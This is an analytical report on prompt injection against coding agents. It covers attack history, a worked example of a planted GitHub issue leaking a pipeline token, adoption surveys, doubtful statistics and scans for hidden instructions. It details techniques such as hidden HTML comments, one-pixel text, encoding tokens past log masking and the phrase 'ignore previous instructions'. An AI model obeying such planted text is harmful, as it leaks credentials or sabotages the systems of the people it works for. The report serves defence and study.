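# Prompt injection in enterprise cloud development: how the threat is changing as coding agents spread

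## What prompt injection is and what coding agents can reach

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, and gets the model to follow them against the intentions of its operator, its user or both. The attack particularly matters to companies that develop software in the cloud, because many of them now run coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and calling outside services. The software around the model, called a harness, assembles the model's input and carries out the tool calls in its output. An injected instruction that changes those calls can therefore change what happens on the company's machines.

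Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, a malicious user types the instructions into the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in third-party content, such as a web page, an email or a bug report, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. The indirect form is the bigger worry for a company with coding agents, because the person at the keyboard is an employee doing ordinary work and the attacker only needs to leave text somewhere the agent will read it.

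### One stream of tokens

Before a model produces anything, the harness joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the results of earlier tool calls. Software splits the joined text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Harnesses label the parts, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are tokens in the same stream, and the weighting is a learned tendency, so no component guarantees that the model will treat a sentence from a web page as quoted text rather than as an instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* attributes this problem to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which processes instructions and untrusted data in one context.

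Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program inserts a visitor's input directly into an SQL command, the visitor can enter a name followed by a quotation mark and more SQL. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the database runs the rest. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, though some still forget to. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the input separately, so the database treats the input as a value and cannot run it as a command.

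Simon Willison, the developer who popularised the term "prompt injection", hoped for the same solution. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) asked for an interface that kept the instruction separate from named slots for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already took "instruction" and "input" separately, but that injection through the input still worked, presumably because both went into the same stream. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

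*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a fix for SQL injection can enforce that difference, but a language model only predicts the next token. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to add the missing distinction. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the flaw, though how far training can reduce it in practice is disputed.

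### From a translation prank to agents

Prompt injection is about as old as the commercial use of instruction-following models. The company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" might work on services that wrap GPT-3. Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term four months before he did. The attack became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed GPT-3 obeying a sentence he had asked it to translate into French. Willison named the attack the next day, after SQL injection. Within the week, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably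 beat prompt injection.

He has since complained that people use the term to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. A developer who confuses the two will dismiss prompt injection as the vendor's problem, when it comes from how the developer's own application mixes trusted and untrusted text.

The first measurements also treated the user as the attacker. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and tried simple handwritten attacks on GPT-3. Their best settings made the model print a string of the attacker's choosing in 58.6% of attempts and leak the application's prompt in 23.6%. The most capable version they tried was the easiest to hijack, while the weakest, text-ada-001, was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts. Those models are obsolete and the results don't predict how current models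 behave, but they showed early that a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by someone outside the conversation. They hid instructions in a web page's HTML comments, which visitors would not see, and Bing Chat followed them when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They also used a malicious email to make a mock email assistant running on GPT-4 forward the message to everyone in the address book.

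They also tested GitHub Copilot, which at that time completed lines of code. Instructions in a comment inside a software package could alter Copilot's suggestions to a developer who opened that package in an editor. The attack was very sensitive to context and much less effective in larger applications. Even when it worked, it only produced a bad suggestion, which a person still had to accept. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, date the loss of this protection to 2024, when assistants gained file access, a command shell, web browsing and tools of their own.

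### Five agents on the path of one bug report

Suppose a company publishes a software library in a public GitHub repository and runs its main service in a cloud account. A customer files an issue (a bug report or request). A triage agent, which usually starts automatically, labels the issue and looks for duplicates. In the build pipeline (the automated jobs that test, build and release the software), another agent tries to reproduce the fault and explains failed runs. A developer then asks the assistant in her editor to find the cause and write a fix. She submits the fix as a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and a review agent comments on it. After release, an agent with cloud operations tools watches the logs and can restart or reconfigure services.

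The company is invented and real permissions vary a great deal, but an arrangement like this would give each agent roughly the following reach.

| Agent | Whose text it reads | Credentials within reach | Where it can send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | Anyone with a GitHub account | A repository token, at least for labels and comments | Public comments |
| Pipeline agent | Authors of issues and pull requests; output of tests and outside packages | Tokens that can push code or publish releases; deployment secrets | Public comments, job logs, uploaded files, the network |
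| Editor assistant | The developer; authors of issues, packages and web pages | Whatever her machine holds, often including cloud keys in a settings file | Web requests, shell commands, pushed code |
| Code reviewer | Whoever opened the pull request | A token to read the repository and post reviews, sometimes to approve changes | Public review comments |
| Cloud operations agent | Colleagues; customers and strangers, through logs and tickets | A cloud role that can read stored data and change services | Cloud services, web requests, chat messages |

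A credential, here and below, is any token, key or role that lets its holder act on a repository or a cloud account.

The column on text is easy to underestimate, especially for the operations agent. Services often log what visitors type, so text entered into a login form may reach the agent that later reads the log. Outsiders have more direct influence if they can alter an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, because a harness loads it as trusted guidance. The weakest attacker in Maloyan and Namiot's threat model has no private access but can publish web pages or documentation and place text in issues, pull requests and code comments. At least four of the five agents could read that text.

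An agent may also be able to reach a file that one of its tools is barred from opening, if another tool can open it. In November 2025 Willison described a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding editor. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type telling the agent to collect code and the user's Amazon cloud keys and visit a web address containing that data. Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open the settings file with the keys because the project had listed it as off limits, so the agent read the file through the command shell, where the rule did not apply.

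### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. Maloyan and Namiot describe three kinds of things that an MCP server, the program an agent connects to, can offer: resources (data to read), prompts (reusable instruction templates) and tools (functions the agent can call). Through MCP, a company can connect its agent to a ticket system, a database and a cloud account without writing a separate integration for each.

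Each connection can add to every column of the table. A ticket system brings in text by strangers, a database brings in private records, and a tool that makes web requests can send data out. The tool's description also goes into the model's context, so the agent reads text written by whoever wrote the server. Maloyan and Namiot call the malicious version of this tool poisoning.

Broad credentials increase the risk. Maloyan and Namiot point out that a repository token gives GitHub's own MCP server blanket access, letting it read individual files in any repository the token covers without requiring confirmation. If one token covers both a public and a private repository, an issue in the public repository can lead the agent to search the private one.

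### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given the compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data with debugging output.

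Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the operators who had installed it, and could not keep the two separate. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, but nobody checked on whose behalf it was writing. His solution was to use capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

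The triage agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the company's token on text from a stranger, and when it posts a comment, GitHub can check only that the token allows comments. But Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the agent. The compiler's code could distinguish the user's file from the operators' file, whereas a model that reads both parties' words as one stream may mistake who asked for what. David C concludes that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this rule would limit a triage agent to the stranger's privileges while it processes the stranger's issue.

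### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quicker test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that content to make the agent fetch secret data and send it out, which is called exfiltration. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft.

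An agent can send data to an attacker through a web request, an image that the user's browser loads from the attacker's address, or a link that the user clicks. An agent on GitHub can also do it through a public comment or pull request. Willison's example of a single tool with all three properties is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues by strangers, read private repositories and open pull requests. He also criticizes MCP more generally for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources, because no vendor can vouch for a combination the user put together.

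In the invented company, the pipeline agent and the editor assistant clearly have all three. The review agent does too if its own token counts as private data, even though the code it reads is public. The test is less useful for an operations agent confined to internal systems, which might have no way to send data out. It covers theft but not sabotage, and an agent that can delete a database or approve a code change can do serious damage without sending data anywhere. A security team needs to ask what the agent can alter as well as what it can leak.

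### One issue, two readers

An outsider might file an issue titled "Export fails on large files", with two sensible paragraphs about the fault. A final sentence asks whoever handles the report to reply with all the settings of the machine that ran the test, including their values. Maintainers often ask for such details, so the request would not stand out to a person or to a filter that searches for suspicious phrases.

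A developer pastes the issue into a chatbot that has no tools and asks for a summary. The model may ignore the odd sentence, or it may follow it and produce a made-up list of settings or an apology for not having any. The developer sees a slightly strange reply, and nothing else happens. Even if the injection worked, the model had no secrets to reveal and no way to send them to anyone.

Now the same issue starts a job in the build pipeline, and no employee has to click on anything for the attack to work. The harness puts the issue's text into the pipeline agent's context, next to the company's instruction to reproduce reported faults. The agent runs a tool that lists the job's settings. Pipelines commonly pass credentials to jobs as settings, so the tool's output brings a repository token into the model's context. The agent then posts its findings, including the token, as a public comment,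 as it does with every report. The outsider, who has been watching his issue, copies the token. Until it expires or somebody revokes it, he can do whatever it permits, and if it permits pushing code, he can change what the company ships.

A good model may well refuse, but how often models refuse has to be measured. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that an attacker needs only one success, and suggests measuring the effort required instead. If each attempt works with probability p, the attacker needs about 1/p attempts. At a success rate of 1%, and if attempts are independent (a generous assumption), a hundred issues give about a 63% chance of at least one leak, and about three hundred give 95%. Maintainers would probably notice three hundred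 strange bug reports, but they would not notice an attacker who copied the public repository, including its pipeline definition, and made the failed attempts on the copy.

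## What surveys and usage counts say about adoption and permissions

A planted bug report can hijack an agent only in a pipeline that runs one, and anyone can roughly count such pipelines in GitHub's public repositories. Workflow files define GitHub's automated jobs, and they can refer by name to ready-made steps ("actions") published by the large AI companies. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files referring to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

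The count could be too high or too low. A repository can contain several such files, and people who copy a repository also copy its workflow files, including ones they never run. But a public search misses companies' private repositories, as well as pipelines that start an agent from a script instead of a published action. There is also no earlier count to compare it with, so the count shows that these agents are common but not how fast they are spreading.

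A workflow file doesn't necessarily let strangers run the agent with access to secrets, either. Isbarov and colleagues had to change the trigger in Google's workflow so that pull requests from forks (outsiders' copies of the repository) would run with the repository's secrets. Maintainers can also require approval before the agent starts. So probably far fewer than 34,000 public pipelines let a stranger start an agent that holds useful credentials, though even a tenth of that number would be more than 3,000 targets.

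### Developers and their employers

Surveys are the main evidence that the use of coding agents is growing. For *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers. It found that in May to July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Since January, Claude Code's share of developers had risen from 18% to 39% and Codex's from 3% to 16%, while Cursor's had fallen from 18% to 12%. A security team that reviewed its developers' most popular tool in January may have needed to review a different one by summer.

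JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted the answers by factors including employment status and familiarity with its own products. It profits from interest in coding agents, but it reported a figure of only about 9% for its own AI tools, so it doesn't seem to have skewed the results in its favour.

The numbers are much lower in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. It found that 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey, but only 50% used them at least weekly. The 40-point gap with JetBrains' survey, taken within a few months of this one, is too big to be chance. Job titles don't explain it, because the full-stack developers in Stack Overflow's poll answered much like everyone else (51% at least weekly). Wording may explain some of it, because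 JetBrains counted agents "in one form or another", whereas Stack Overflow offered a separate answer for AI tools that are not autonomous, which 16% chose. But another 21% of Stack Overflow's respondents used no AI at all, which is too many for wording to explain, so the two companies must have reached different groups of people.

The rise from 31% to 59% has a similar problem. Over the same period, the share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used no AI at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. A change in who answered the survey seems likelier than a split in the profession between heavy users and abstainers.

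The yearly survey behind the 31% relies on volunteers, who mostly hear of it through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In 2026 Stack Overflow also changed its AI question and stopped asking respondents whether they were professional developers. These changes make it hard to extend the older series, in which use of any AI tool rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, the organisers of another open survey, with 7,258 web developers, warn of a bias towards high numbers because a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it.

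Adoption is clearly growing, but estimates of the exact rate are not very reliable. The best-documented figures for companies, rather than individual developers, come from the consultancy McKinsey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents (going beyond experiments and pilots), up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. For software coding agents, 31% of respondents at the large organisations reported scaling.

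McKinsey collected 1,719 responses in May and June, including 595 from the large organisations. Random error for those 595 is about four points either way, so the 13-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the respondents came from 97 countries and that McKinsey weighted them by their countries' share of global GDP.

The McKinsey numbers are of limited use to a security team for two reasons. First, of the roughly 1,500 respondents who described their own use of AI at work, 72% were executives or senior managers. They would probably know that their company had bought coding agents, but might not know which of those agents can push code. Second, the answers are somewhat inconsistent. About 20% of all respondents said their organisations were scaling software coding agents, but according to IDM, only 10% reported scaling agents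 in software engineering. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps in a workflow, so many respondents may have been thinking of coding tools that do less than that. The difference matters for prompt injection because a tool that only suggests code cannot leak a token by itself.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, tracks 53 agentic projects, 28 of which are coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. The five fastest-growing projects are all coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. These figures describe the projects on OWASP's list rather than how widely they are used, so they are little help in estimating how many companies are exposed. Seven of the projects release updates at least daily, so a review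 of what an agent can do may be out of date within a week.

### What agents may do, and who knows it

Exposure also depends on what companies allow their agents to do. In Stack Overflow's poll, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run fully on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. These figures are mildly reassuring about the assistant in a developer's editor, but much less so about triage and pipeline agents, which usually start without anyone at the keyboard and which respondents may not have had in mind.

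More companies seem to have adopted AI coding tools than have set rules for them. The research firm UserEvidence surveyed 831 software engineers and operations staff in March 2026 for Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development*. Among respondents, 97% used AI coding assistants, but only 30% of teams had what the report calls full governance of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* reports that a quarter had no defined policy on AI coding. Black Duck sells software security products, and the sample could include its customers. Governance is also an imprecise measure of permissions, since a company could have a thorough policy on reviewing AI-written code and still give its agents too much access.

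Two figures about readiness circulate more widely but are less well documented. The first is from Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* reports that most organisations planned to deploy agentic AI in their business, and that 29% said they were prepared to secure those deployments. *Prompt injection explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, gives the same finding as 83% planning to deploy agents and 29% feeling ready to do so securely. Neither article gives the number of respondents, their jobs or the question they were asked. Being prepared differs from feeling ready, and it's unclear whether the 29% is a share of all respondents or only of those with plans. Cisco sells products for securing such deployments.

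The second figure comes from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group that promotes a security standard for AI agents. In it, 21% of executives reported complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access, according to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*. More than 40 security executives and a Stanford research lab contributed to the briefing. Their experience is a good reason to take its advice seriously, but we can't tell from it who answered the survey. An honest executive at a well-run company might also hesitate to claim complete visibility into anything, so the other 79% could include companies with a good inventory and companies with none.

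Records from cloud accounts would be better evidence than any of this, because they show what an agent's role can do. The closest source is telemetry from Orca Security, a cloud security company. In *2026 State of AI Security*, Woo (2026) describes data from the second quarter of 2026 on the AI packages, agent deployments and cloud infrastructure of more than 1,200 organisations across Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds. Woo concludes that adoption has outpaced security on practically every dimension Orca measured. Orca collects the data through its own platform, so the sample leaves out organisations that don't use it.

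An inventory of deployments is only the first step towards measuring excess permissions. Someone would then have to list everything an agent's credential allows, log what the agent uses over a few months, and count the permissions it did not use. For MCP servers, the list would have to cover every service behind the server. Public evidence of this kind is scarce, although part of the work is easy. A 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues, cited by Isbarov and colleagues, examined 2.7 million GitHub workflow files for misused permissions and exposed secrets. It covered ordinary automation rather than AI agents, but a researcher could take the same approach to the 30,000 or so files that call Claude Code.

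### The 340% rise in attacks

One of the most repeated statistics about prompt injection is that attacks rose by 340% in a year. It is usually attributed to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for AI agents, says a CIS report from April 2026 documents a rise of about 340% in recorded attempts, based on "industry threat intelligence" from late 2025. He also credits CIS with the finding that about two thirds of successful attacks went unnoticed for more than 72 hours.

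Kelly lists his sources, so they can be checked. On its web page for the report, *Prompt Injections* (2026), the Center for Internet Security (CIS) calls prompt injection "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments. It bases this on the wide adoption of generative AI, the technology's susceptibility to such attacks and attackers' intent, and it cites open-source reporting that attackers are already trying the technique. This is an analyst's judgement, and neither the web page nor the CIS press release, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), gives a count of attacks. Kelly's third source on the report is a fairly detailed summary, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. The only yearly increase it reports is in adoption. In a survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, the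 share who said employees used generative AI in daily work rose from 53% to 82%.

CIS's press release does not mention a 340% rise in attacks, which would be a strange omission if CIS had found one. Other companies present the same number as their own. Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* lists a 340% increase among the key findings of an analysis of more than 10,000 incidents, but the methodology is in a report that readers must download. ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* attributes the same figure to OrcaRouter. Three independent datasets are unlikely to produce exactly the same growth rate, so the publications probably took the number from one another.

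None of these accounts comes with a public definition of an attack, a starting number or a description of who did the monitoring. A 340% rise means 4.4 times as many attempts, which could be 44 instead of 10 or 44,000 instead of 10,000. Security teams should leave this figure out of their risk assessments until someone provides the data.

### The 73% of deployments

The other popular statistic has a similar history. Vectra AI writes that prompt injection "appears in over 73% of production AI deployments assessed during security audits", and attributes this to OWASP. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* makes the same attribution in almost the same words. But AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) attributes the 73% to Cisco and calls the deployments "vulnerable". None of the three explains who carried out the audits, how many systems they covered or what counted as a finding.

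The wording is also ambiguous. A reader could easily take "appears in" to mean that attackers had injected instructions into 73% of companies' AI systems, but an auditor would more likely mean that a test injection worked. In that case, 73% would not be alarming by the field's standards, because any model that reads outsiders' text is susceptible to some degree, and the result would depend mainly on how hard the auditors tried. There is no visible method to support either reading.

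Vectra AI and Prem AI also say that only 34.7% of organisations have deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection. Kelly traces this figure to a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, published in December 2025. Exactly 100 unweighted answers can't produce 34.7%, so some people presumably skipped the question. Even if VentureBeat had chosen its respondents at random, with a sample this small the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%.

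### More exposure and more attacks

Many of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against the attacks, and these companies have a reason to publish them. They gain when readers believe that attacks are soaring and that their competitors are unprepared. Kelly's article follows the 340% figure with a section on how Waxell's product handles the problem, and Vectra AI's article ends similarly. The companies also choose the survey question, the threshold for being "ready" and which results to publish. Their numbers are therefore weak evidence of demand for their own products. That doesn't mean they are lying, and people who work for them often know the attacks better than anyone else. *GitInject* has four authors, one of whom also works at an AI security company, but his employer hardly matters because anyone with a GitHub account can repeat the code search.

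Even the solid adoption figures can't show that attacks are increasing. The number of successful attacks is roughly the number of exposed agents, times the attempts per agent, times the success rate, and adoption surveys provide evidence only about the first. If the rise from 27% to 40% at large firms meant about 1.5 times as many exposed agents, a one-third fall in the success rate would cancel it. Successful attacks could also grow faster than adoption. An attack that works on one installation of a popular tool may work on many others, so the spread of Claude Code to 39% of developers gives attackers more reason to study it.

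Counts of recorded attacks also depend on how many attacks people notice. When companies install detectors, they record more attempts even if attackers do nothing new, and more GitHub issues and pull requests would bring more suspicious text even if the rate of abuse stayed constant. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab that contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that large long-term studies comparing incident rates under different security frameworks do not yet exist.

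OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks for language-model applications keeps prompt injection in first place, although the number of known incidents is limited, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP found that practitioners' concern about leaks of sensitive information closely matched the evidence of incidents, but their concern about prompt injection did not. Practitioners may be overestimating the threat, or they may be right about attacks that few companies can detect.

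## Counts of hidden instructions on the web and on GitHub

Researchers can search the open web and public repositories for planted instructions without waiting for a victim to notice an attack. In 2026, three teams did so on a large scale. They found that people hide instructions for AI systems from human readers, but that few of these instructions are attempts to steal or destroy anything.

### The open web

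Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They compiled the phrases by collecting known attacks and swapping in other verbs and nouns. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They also searched for such phrases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The searches returned 31,206 matches in total. Many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, and after manual review the researchers accepted 15,387 as genuine instructions to an AI system.

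Common Crawl supplied 12,075 of the hidden instructions, or about 10 per million addresses. They were on only 285 hosts, about one host in 87,000. Across all three sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the instances, and the most common one, which tells the model to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. A single site owner who adds one line to every page can therefore raise the total a lot, even if nobody else has taken up prompt injection.

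Most of the instructions seem to come from site owners annoyed with scrapers. Khodayari and colleagues tagged 8,894 instances as attempts to disrupt the AI system, nearly all by making it produce junk. They tagged 4,093 as attempts to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 as attempts to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI to include a certain word in its reply. An instance could have more than one tag. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and most of those were just requests for the model's system prompt. Commands appeared in 157, including some to delete files or databases. The data extraction attempts and the commands matter most for a company with coding agents, and they make up about 1% of the total.

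Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection in the earlier copy. This does not necessarily mean that the number of pages with injections grew by half in a year, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners removed an injection before October 2025.

The same team tested whether the instructions work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 distinct prompts, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which lacks the markup showing that a sentence was hidden. The rates for formats with more markup are artificially low because long pages exceeded some models' input limits and those models produced nothing usable. None of the models had tools,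 so the test measured corrupted summaries rather than stolen credentials.

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages each. Google searched for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the instructions it found were pranks, promotion of businesses, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. It also found a few instructions, mostly crude, to steal data or delete a user's files. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and it thought many of the people writing the instructions were experimenting.

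Google repeated the scan on several editions and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure gets a lot of attention because none of the other counts shows attacks increasing, but it is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers. A rise from 25 cases to 33, for example, could easily be chance. A 32% rise would stand out from random variation only if there were at least roughly 90 cases in November, all independent of each other, and the repeated templates show that cases on the web are far from independent. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in the size of the editions. It expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated, but mainly because agents are becoming more capable and attacks cheaper.

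### Examples from security companies

Some security companies have published smaller collections from their own monitoring. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes 22 techniques that attackers used to hide or phrase their instructions. The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use.

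Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. One page contains, in plain view, a command to delete what looks like a backup folder. A coding agent with shell access could come across that page while researching something else. Several of the other pages look more like jokes or attempts to deter scrapers. One contains a request for a poem about corn, and another has an instruction to repeat the word "cows" throughout the summary. Sewani takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but it could also come from people copying each other's jokes.

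These collections are useful catalogues of techniques, but they can't show how common the attacks are, because neither company says how many pages it checked. They also overlap, since both include the same page telling agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers both the Google and Forcepoint reports and opens by claiming that the web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps. Ten pages don't support that claim, and Google's 32% supports it only weakly.

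Researchers at the security vendor Zscaler documented two campaigns in which attackers pushed their pages up the search results so that AI agents would find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One page, which was part of a payment scam, posed as software documentation, which coding agents often look up.

### Searching GitHub for text that people can't see

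GitHub is a better place than the general web to look for attacks on coding agents, because agents with real permissions routinely read its issues and pull requests. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Both work at Radware, a security company, but they released every finding with the reason for its label, so others can check the labels.

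People write GitHub issues in Markdown, a formatting language that allows HTML comments. GitHub doesn't display these comments, but an agent that receives the raw text receives them too. In July 2026 somebody filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, about a crash when an API key contained special characters. In a hidden comment, they told the project's deduplication agent about a fictitious maintenance mode and instructed it to store an encoded copy of its access token where a later step in the job might print it. The encoding would have bypassed GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

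To find such cases, Nakibly and Babo collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created between June and September 2026. For earlier months and for comments, they used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which added about 47.6 million items. In August 2026 the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers collected themselves, so their data contain only a small fraction of all comments.

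They also tried searching a month of GitHub data for phrases, as the web studies had done. Of 123 candidates, 116 were false positives. Some were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and others were security reports that quoted an attack. So for the main study they searched for all hidden text, whatever its wording, and then narrowed down the results.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
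| Hidden text present, not counting routine software markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model as possibly aimed at an AI agent | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Left after removing text from templates | 5,251 |
| Accepted after manual review | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of the items the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, with guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new item. If the template tells AI agents to identify themselves, every pull request that uses it seems to contain a hidden instruction from the person who opened it. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of the projects' templates since August 2025. They ignored differences in case, punctuation and spacing, and accepted near matches, such as texts that shared at least 85% of their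 combined vocabulary. They dropped an item only if all its hidden text came from a template.

Reviewers then went through the remaining 5,251 items by hand. They rejected 1,901 as false positives or as tests that owners ran on their own agents. Another 1,028 were markers that only conventional software read or for which the researchers could find no reader. The last 41 rejected items were openly declared security tests or attacks on build pipelines that involved no AI.

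The stronger model was especially bad at recognising attacks. It labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found 11 more attacks among items the model had given milder labels, which brought their total to 43. Figures from automated detectors are therefore suspect unless someone has checked a sample by hand.

Manual review can't recover attacks that the models missed. The fast model used for the first screening followed the instructions in several of these attacks in a later test, so a well-written attack might have caused it to classify an item as harmless. The researchers tried to prevent this by marking the hidden text as data, but they have no estimate of how many attacks the screening missed.

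### Four uses of hidden text

That leaves 2,281 pieces of hidden text for AI agents in 435 repositories, or 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with a rate of 13 per million on the web, but their web rate includes Khodayari and colleagues' results from Censys and Shodan, which are not part of the 1.2 billion addresses. The two studies also counted different things, so the similarity doesn't mean much.

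Two thirds of the findings (1,519) are what Nakibly and Babo call first-party orchestration, in which a project uses hidden text to instruct or coordinate its own agents. In 374 cases, called content override, the author wanted to steer what an AI writes. These are mostly harmless. For example, 43 ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. In one pull request, the author included a long plan for the AI and labelled it as invisible to human reviewers. This is more troubling because the agent reviewing the change reads text that the human reviewer doesn't see.

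Another 345 findings are defensive. Most are instructions for contributors' agents to leave certain parts of a pull request to a human, or to disclose their tool and model. A few are traps. One project's form includes an instruction for automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title, which shows the maintainers that a machine wrote the contribution.

The other 43 are attacks, which Nakibly and Babo define as texts that try to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. Whether a sentence is an attack can therefore depend on who wrote it. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring its software, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking the project.

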